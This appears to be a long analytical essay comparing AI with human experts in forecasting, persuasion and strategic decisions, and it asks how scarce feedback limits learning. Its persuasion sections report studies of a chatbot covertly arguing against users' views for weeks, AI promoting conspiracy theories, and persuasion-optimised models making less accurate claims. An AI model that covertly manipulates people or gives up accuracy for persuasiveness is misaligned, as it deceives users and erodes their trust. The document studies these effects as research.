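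Metaculus avoids that problem by giving people and machines the same questions at about the same time. Wilson (2026) describes the spring tournament in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions to keep luck out of the selection.

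The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bot team gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
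|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the bots gave what happened a 50% probability, the professionals gave it 61%. At −0.26, the professionals would have given it 50.1%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

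People still did better individually. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help either. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, looks equally close and shows how much luck affects the rankings. A bot from the company Preseen finished third in the spring, behind two people, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found it in 40th place partway through the summer. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places by late August. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

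### The dispute over copied prices

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions and rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. The company also suspects that the machines may be copying.

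ForecastBench includes the current market price with each market question. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 36 cents implies a 36% chance. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is little evidence that 100% was a better estimate than the market's.

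The institute accepts that dataset questions suit machines, because it helps to look up figures and work out how often something happens. It considered Cassi's lead on market questions significant because these often concern one-off events that need judgment. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

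Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by simply submitting the price. ForecastBench reports results on an index where, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. On market questions in August 2026, the index looked like this:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
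| Anyone who copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Good Judgment's suspicion about copying looks right for ordinary models. Without the price, they barely do better than guessing, and with it, they do worse than if they had copied it exactly. But copying can't explain Cassi's score, even if Cassi looked up a more recent price than the one in its prompt. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

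It is less certain that Cassi's system beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries, and none was demonstrably better than the market price after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both pass. Dominus argues that those two can be tested separately because other people had already singled them out. That argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it led the same leaderboard.

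Cassi openly uses market prices. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using prices this way is sensible, but it means that some of Cassi's accuracy comes from traders. The investment firm Bridgewater found signs of independent skill in its own system. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, that system was less accurate than heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone, which would not have happened if the system had only copied the price.

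### Training on resolved questions

Machines can learn by forecasting the answers to old questions, but a person who tried this would remember what had happened. If a model's training text stops in June 2024, for example, developers can give it a question that opened that autumn, along with news from before the question opened, and score its forecast immediately.

The news has to be free of hindsight, but publishers sometimes edit old articles after the event. To check for this, Lu collected articles for 130 questions on the day each question opened. The models did about as well on these as on questions whose articles Lu had gathered afterwards.

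Training then works much as it does in mathematics, except that the best forecast often doesn't get the best score. Say a model answers 60%, 70% and 80% to a question whose true chance is 70%. If the event happens, 80% gets the best Brier score, and if it doesn't, 60% does. The 70% forecast scores best only over many such questions. If seven out of ten events happen, the squared errors add up to 2.10 for 70% and 2.20 for each of the others.

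Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the usual method does, can undo even this, because it makes every question count about equally and shrinks the extra penalty for being confidently wrong. Over the same ten questions, the standardised scores add up to about +4.3 for 80%, +1.1 for 70% and −5.4 for 60%, so the model would learn to be overconfident even though the outcomes are accurate. Leaving out the division fixes the problem in this example.

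For training, *Automated Oracle* recommends the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but that also means a single 99% forecast that turns out wrong can dominate the results of a small test.

In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and two colleagues tested how much training on real outcomes improves forecasts. They had two small open models produce pairs of forecasts, then trained each model to prefer whichever forecast had been closer to the outcome. They also trained other copies of the models on scrambled outcomes. The models trained on real outcomes became more accurate than those copies, and about as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o. The gain did not make them superhuman forecasters. In Lu's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.188, far behind o3.

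Much of the progress since then may have causes other than outcome feedback. xAI's entry in late 2025 averaged eight forecasts from an early version of a general model with ordinary search tools. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. But general models may also have trained on resolved questions, so this evidence doesn't show how much outcome feedback contributed.

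People in the Good Judgment Project improved after seeing far fewer outcomes, partly because instructors could tell them to start from base rates. A prompt can give a model the same advice. The model's main advantage is that it can be trained on thousands of old questions, and every copy benefits.

Models can practice on past questions whose outcomes are already known, but this advantage over people shrinks as the questions cover longer periods. To practice on ten-year questions from 2016, a model would need to have read nothing written since 2016, and all the outcomes would come from the same decade. More computing power can't provide outcomes from other decades. People and machines therefore face much the same shortage of feedback on long-range forecasts.

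### What a tie can't settle

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly people in teams. A tie is consistent with that prediction, but it counts against the idea that machines need fast, clean feedback to match the best people, although questions with set dates still provide a kind of verification.

Machines on their way past the human level would also tie with humans for a while, so a tie alone doesn't show whether machine accuracy has reached a shared ceiling or is still rising. Astral Codex Ten expects to have a good idea of which is happening within a year of July 2026, and a decisive answer within two.

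The Metaculus results don't yet show whether the bots are levelling off. The bots gained about one point between spring and summer, but the p-value for that change was 0.784, which implies a margin of error of about seven points either way. They may have improved by as much as eight points or got worse by as much as six.

If a forecast were already as accurate as possible, combining it with another could not improve it. Bridgewater's result therefore suggests that the market price was short of the limit, as does any real lead that superforecasters have over prices. The size of the gap is unclear, and a small one would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are "essentially near" the limit.

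Equally accurate forecasters can still differ in usefulness. When Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the system researched the question and gave a probability of 7% within five minutes, for $8. Human superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars.

### Questions that never resolve

Preseen's system gave 8.8% for the same question about colds, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but they may all be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040. Until then, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If it gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each of winning, at least one number must be wrong. Researchers have found that models with more consistent forecasts also tend to get better Brier scores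 later, though consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may not do as well on unusual ones. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI did solve one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander counts this among many failures and says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

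Many of the questions that matter most for decisions are conditional, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, that forecast can't be scored. Forecasters can score only forecasts whose condition comes true, so they never see the comparison that a decision depends on. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander they thought machines were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

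Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already heading into recession, and the election result won't change that. Voters blame the government, so the opposition has a 70% chance of winning if a recession is coming and a 40% chance otherwise. The chance of recession is then 64% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. Both numbers are right, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from them that electing the opposition makes a recession more likely.

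One remedy is to forecast separately for each combination of circumstances. In this example, once the forecaster specifies whether a recession is already on its way, the winner makes no difference. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the list includes whatever really links the two events.

The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether machines can make causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can compare what happens with and without the change and measure its true effect. Real politics is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander hopes the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to causal ones will be similar in both.

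## Persuaders and the feedback they get

When someone supports a policy after talking to a campaigner, the campaigner never sees what that person would have thought without the conversation. No one can go back and check, as researchers can when they reload a saved game to see what a different decision would have led to. How much campaigners can still learn depends on the kind of persuasion.

A charity fundraiser finds out within minutes whether someone will give, but some donors would have given anyway, and small improvements are hard to notice. Suppose one way of opening the conversation brings in 20 donations per 100 conversations and another brings in 22. By the usual sample-size formula, a fundraiser would need about 6,500 conversations with each opening, or 13,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The professional canvassers in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert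 Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

A competitive debater gets a verdict after every round, but the judges base it on who argued better. A debater could therefore win hundreds of rounds without learning whether they had changed anyone's mind.

Campaign advisers have the worst feedback. An election produces one result, which also reflects the economy, the candidates and the other side's campaign. If a new approach added half a percentage point to a candidate's vote share, and other factors made results vary by 5 points, detecting the gain would take about 1,600 elections with the approach and 1,600 without it.

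### When a conversation seems to go well

Persuaders can also watch how people react, but a friendly reaction is a poor guide to whether someone's opinion has changed. Some people agree just to end the conversation, and others enjoy an argument without being persuaded by it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people often like the messages that persuade them, but that making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily change attitudes.

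*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. People rated the system as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory, but large changes of belief were more common when it argued against it. A persuader who relied on these ratings would have misjudged which conversations changed people's minds the most.

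Opinions that do change tend to drift back, and a canvasser who never meets the person again doesn't find out. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of discussing politics with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, the effects of both human and AI persuaders had shrunk substantially when people were surveyed again five to ten months later.

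### Whether professionals know what persuades

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found that campaign professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would change opinions. This suggests that experience had not taught the professionals what works. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers asked members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

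That result could mean that professionals fail to learn, or that messages hardly differ, leaving little to learn. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the second possibility in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. They obtained the complete archive of advertising tests that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. It covers 146 randomised experiments, 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns could not have hidden disappointing results.

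| Contests | Average effect of an ad on vote choice | Standard deviation of ads' true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Below presidential level, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Below presidential level, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

(The 1.4 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the article's 1.5.)

The differences are small in absolute terms, but ads are commonly 50% better or worse than average. So there is something to know about what works, at least in ads, though general theories don't predict it. Hewitt and colleagues coded each ad for features that academics or campaigners believe to be persuasive, such as negativity, new facts, appeals to anger and testimonials. Features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. An adviser who had correctly worked out what succeeded in 2018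 could therefore have been wrong about 2020.

Campaigns can get round this by testing their ads on a sample of voters before paying to broadcast them. If a campaign could perfectly measure the effects of five ads typical of the 2020 contests below presidential level, the best would move votes by about 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for an ad picked at random. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on such tests. But the survey is an imperfect stand-in for an election, and effects in the field are about 100 times smaller by the article's own conversion factor.

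Some experts predict the effects of persuasive messages better than the public does. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. Seven messages on one subject are much weaker evidence than 172 messages on 21 subjects, but the result is a reason not to dismiss professional intuition in every setting.

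### AI against trained persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who had a much better claim to be expert persuaders than the average campaign worker has. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a persuader and rated the policy again. A computer randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

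| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion change, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

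The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

AI was more persuasive than every group, on all ten issues. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional person, but an analysis without that adjustment found fewer apparent exceptions than chance alone would produce.

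Canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did about as well as crowd workers who had practised on 13. The canvassers' experience was in raising money, so it may not have transferred to arguing about the pension age.

The fourth experiment tested the canvassers on fundraising, their usual work. Eighteen of them came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. In results published in June 2026, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more.

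The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from those two figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from zero to 13 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is more certain, with a margin of error of about 4 pence either way. No amateurs took part, so the experiment can't show whether years of immediate feedback had made the canvassers better than anyone else at fundraising. When participants received another £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave.

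The setting favored the machines. Everyone had to type, which canvassers presumably don't usually do. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

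### What coaching changed

Before the second experiment, none of the human persuaders had been told how far they had changed anyone's opinion. The debaters had held practice conversations without seeing the results, and the tournament players had learned only whether they had reached the next round. For that experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and were shown their results.

The persuaders spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them transcripts of their past conversations, marked with how much each one had persuaded the other person. They could also practise against the AI that had beaten them, read the AI's instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. This is far better feedback than persuaders normally get.

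The debaters changed their behaviour but hardly became more persuasive. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more checkable factual claims per conversation (a 54% increase). Their effect on opinion rose by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

Feedback may still help persuaders. Each debater had only around 20 scored conversations to study, far too few to show which arguments worked, just as the therapists had too few patients. The tool also gave the debaters something to imitate, but much of what the AI did was impossible for them to copy. It averaged 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds.

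Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Most of this change came from restricting the AI, since the debaters improved only slightly with coaching, and that improvement may have been due to chance.

The AI was no more persuasive than an excellent debater when it was limited to the same number of words. Its advantage came from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Human and AI groups that made more claims also changed opinions more.

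Quantity isn't the whole explanation. The debaters' 54% increase implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Apparently each of their claims was more persuasive, or they persuaded in ways that a count of claims misses. The AI also kept about 70% of its effect when its messages were cut to a sixth of their length, so the extra words brought diminishing returns. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly found that, in conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, halving the length of the AI's replies very probably preserved at least half of the effect. Telling the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument, however, weakened the effect sharply.

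Writing speed also isn't a trivial advantage, because it depends on having enough to say. A human debater who could type at superhuman speed would soon run out of facts about the two-child benefit cap. The AI needs to know the facts and retrieve them within a second. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, but neither knowledge nor fast retrieval comes from practising persuasion. People who expected AI to lag at persuasion because it has nowhere to practise overlooked that it might win without being better at choosing what to say. Its lead might also vanish in a format that gives both sides the same two minutes to speak.

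### Opinion surveys as a verifier

Surveying people's opinions before and after a conversation produces a number that a computer can read, so these surveys could in principle serve as a verifier for persuasion. The 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

Their most successful training method used a reward model, which learns to predict the score an attempt would get. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

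Survey feedback added 2.3 points to the average change of opinion produced by two open models from Meta. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but the gain was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a conversation can look persuasive because the person was easy to persuade, so a model that copies it is partly learning from luck.

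The reward model also helped leading commercial models much less, adding only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce such similar replies that the reward model had little to choose between. They also expect that a reward model that could choose among different persuasion strategies would do better. The method only selected among replies the model could already write, and the researchers did not run thousands of rounds of reinforcement on measured opinions, so the result is a lower limit on what survey feedback can do.

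At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations took about 8,400 hours. At the £12 an hour paid in the 2026 experiments, that would cost roughly £100,000, less than Barber and Denain's figure for a good copy of Slack. Money is a smaller obstacle than the need for a new person or a new topic for every score, because someone who has already heard an argument can't hear it for the first time again.

Survey feedback also shaped the instructions given to the 2026 models. The earlier study had compared eight ways of telling a model how to persuade. Emphasising facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the research literature did worse than the plain request: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experiences. The 2026 experiments on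 opinions used the most effective instruction, so their designers had relied on persuasion scores to choose the models' strategy, although the models hadn't needed training on those scores.

An opinion survey can verify how far people's views moved, but not whether what they heard was true. Selecting replies with the reward model made the open models' claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The errors look more like a side effect of packing in as many claims as possible than the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive.

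### From paid participants to ordinary users

All these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

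Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

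The covert and open conversations differed in two ways. The covert chatbot hid its purpose, and it could argue only when users raised the subject, which may not have been often for an economic policy, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The gap therefore suggests that attention matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the AI was a poor persuader when it had the chance. No human tried to persuade users covertly, so the experiment can't show whether humans or AI are better at it. Some of the 21 points would presumably also fade, as the effects did in Britain.

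Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that attention is the bottleneck. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A million dollars would therefore win over roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That advantage could decide a close race, but it is much smaller than the laboratory results might suggest.

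Advertising has the same difficulty holding people's attention. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads. But people have to choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas they see ads whether or not they want to.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks why such persuasive systems have had no visible effect on the world. Tadepalli thinks the answer matters beyond politics because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-score tasks where people can compare test results with real-world results. If skill in the test doesn't carry over to the real world, the same may be true of other hard-to-score tasks.

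The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than it seems. A campaign couldn't tell if AI had gained it half a point, for the same reason that its advisers can't learn from election results. The eight-week experiment is better evidence because it had a control group. Its results suggest a shortage of opportunities to persuade more than a shortage of skill.

### Acting against one's own interest

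Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest. The experiments comparing AI with trained people do not test this directly, because they measured policy opinions, and changing one's mind about the monarchy is not an action or obviously against one's interest. But the results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If expert humans were near the limit of persuasion in general, no system should have beaten them by 4 to 6 points on a task where they managed about 8.

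The donation experiment comes closest to testing the prediction. It used trained opponents and measured a real action that cost participants money. But participants could lose at most £1, and many people are glad to have given to a children's charity, so the result may not apply to persuading someone to hand their savings to a swindler.

Costello and colleagues' work bears on a different part of the prediction. Their AI systems were about as good at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it, and being misled is arguably against anyone's interest. However, the experiments involved no trained human persuaders, and beliefs changed more than behaviour did. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the case against a conspiracy had a large effect on what they wrote, while the case for it had little. The systems were also much worse at promoting conspiracies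 when instructed to say only accurate things. The covert chatbot experiment doesn't test the prediction either, because it had no human comparison and measured opinions about a policy.

A direct test would compare how well AI and trained human persuaders can get people to do something that clearly leaves them worse off. Researchers can't ethically do this with large stakes, but they could offer participants a choice of two bonuses and have the persuader argue for the smaller one.

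Even if AI won that test, Narayanan and Kapoor could claim to have been partly right about why. The slowed-down AI did no better than the coached debaters, which fits their view that machines win through speed. If the result carries over, they were wrong to assume that speed matters little in persuasion.

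## Strategists and the feedback they get

A strategist may face only a handful of comparable decisions in a career, whereas researchers can test the effect of a conversation on thousands of people by surveying them before and after it. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes strategic decisions as commitments of resources that shape long-term performance, such as entering a new market or funding long-term research. The stakes are high, the choices depend on each other and are hard to reverse, and the results are late and noisy. Often there is no clear precedent. Opponents also adapt, and there is no record of what the rejected option would have led to.

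### What one market entry can teach

Suppose a Danish furniture company opens ten shops in Poland, and after five years the Polish business is still losing money.

The managers can learn a lot about parts of the decision. Within weeks they know which sofas sell, and within months they know how far rents, wages and delivery costs differ from the plan. They can also run small experiments, such as advertising in only half the towns.

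It is much harder to tell whether entering Poland was a mistake. Interest rates rose, so fewer people moved home and bought furniture. A local rival cut its prices when the shops opened, which it might not have done if the company had started with two shops instead of ten. Nobody knows what the same money would have earned in Denmark. The company's next expansion abroad will also differ, partly because rivals have now seen how it operates.

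Even without these complications, one result would reveal little. Suppose a good plan makes a profit within five years 50% of the time, and a poor plan 30% of the time. Managers who began by giving their plan a 50% chance of being good should lower that to 42% after a loss or raise it to 63% after a profit. By the usual sample-size formula, the company would need about 90 entries with good plans and 90 with poor ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one entry every two years, those 180 entries would take 360 years.

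A model that learned only from this company's history would have the same problem. A model could also learn from thousands of other companies' market entries, but failed companies often leave poor records, and even successful ones seldom document the markets they decided not to enter.

### Whether executives should trust their intuition

Kahneman and Klein treat warfare as a highly valid environment, like poker, but long-term political forecasting as almost hopeless. They offer no data on warfare. They say Klein's account of how fire commanders decide also fits military command, but that account doesn't cover how often officers decide well.

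The two classifications are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A commander choosing between two routes needs to know only which is more likely to work this week. A government deciding whether to invade may need a long-term political forecast of how the country will be governed in 20 years. One war can involve both kinds of decision, so the comparison with poker shouldn't extend to everything called strategy.

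A poker player can also see the results of more hands in a weekend than a general sees battles in a lifetime. A general may therefore have too few chances to learn even what is predictable about war.

Kahneman and Klein disagreed more clearly about business decisions. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, they discussed market entry, acquisitions and investment in research. Klein thought that none of these takes place in a high-validity environment, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition and then examine it critically. Kahneman trusted experts' intuition mainly on problems they had met many times, as surgeons have. He was much more wary of it on nearly unique problems, because an executive can feel sure about a new product without considering that a rival may be further ahead.

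Klein and Kahneman disagreed about where checklists are most useful. Klein liked them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but thought that ambiguous situations call for expertise. Kahneman thought executives need checklists most where validity is low, because a list of questions about where the information came from can curb overconfidence. Both liked the "premortem", Klein's technique for looking for mistakes before any feedback arrives, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why.

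### How much chief executives matter

If executives differ in strategic skill, some should get consistently better results than others in similar circumstances. Researchers usually look for this in return on assets, a company's yearly profit as a percentage of the value of its assets. They work out how much of the variation in returns the year, the industry and the company explain, then credit chief executives with any further variation that coincides with their time in charge. Most estimates of the chief executives' share of the variation have been near 15%.

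Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that researchers who use this method mistake luck for leadership. According to Carrier Management (2015), his data covered the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012. Chief executives seemed to account for 17.7% of the variation in returns. But when he replaced the returns with random numbers, chief executives still seemed to account for 13.3%.

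This happens because few chief executives stay long enough for luck to even out. A very similar dataset that two other researchers assembled has about 5.6 years of returns per chief executive, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points. If those returns were pure luck, chief executives' averages would still have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and roughly one in six chief executives would appear to add at least that much to yearly returns.

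Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation was clearly distinguishable from chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated his analysis in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* and then tried two other methods. The first was a standard correction for the number of variables, since adding one for each of thousands of chief executives makes any model seem to explain more. The second was a multilevel model, which accounts for yearly results being grouped by chief executive, company and industry.

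| Method | Chief executives' share, real returns | Their share, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (Fitza) | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Standard method (Quigley and Graffin) | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Standard method with correction (Quigley and Graffin) | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model (Quigley and Graffin) | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza seems to have subtracted too much. His random data contained only luck, whereas year, industry, company and chief executive together explain more than half the variation in real returns. In Quigley and Graffin's analysis, the unexplained share was 82% for the random numbers and 44% for the real returns. Reducing the 11.0% he subtracted in the same proportion gives about 6%. The share attributed to chief executives would then be about 12%, close to the corrected figure in the table.

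Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. His first set of random numbers had been independent from year to year, but real luck can last. High oil prices might make the head of an oil company look good for an entire tenure, and none of the methods in the table could be used to identify that as luck. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, changed the standard method in several ways to take better account of each chief executive's circumstances, and got a larger estimate than most.

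The estimates run from almost nothing to more than a fifth, mainly because the studies disagree about what results luck alone would produce. The associations they find also need not be causal. For example, a board might appoint a new chief executive just as the company was about to recover anyway.

Even if researchers agreed on a figure, we could infer little from it about how a machine would compare, because these studies measure differences *among* chief executives. If all chief executives were equally good, their share of the variation in results would be zero, even though replacing one with a beginner might ruin the company. The share would also be zero if they all fell equally far short of what is possible. A large share would at least show that it matters who is in charge, which is a reason to think better decisions would improve results.

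### Why a spectacular success can be a bad sign

A board choosing a strategist has to judge candidates by their records, and the most impressive records can be misleading. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a mathematical model and support it with two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, these were experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation over three years. The experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

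Suppose a boom happens once in 20 years, and there are 100 reckless forecasters and 100 careful ones. The reckless ones predict a boom 30% of the time, whatever the evidence. The careful ones predict it in 10% of boom years and 1% of other years. When the boom comes, 30 reckless forecasters and 10 careful ones will have predicted it, so three-quarters of the forecasters who become famous for predicting it are reckless. Over the whole 20 years, a reckless forecaster makes 6.4 mistakes on average and a careful one makes 1.1.

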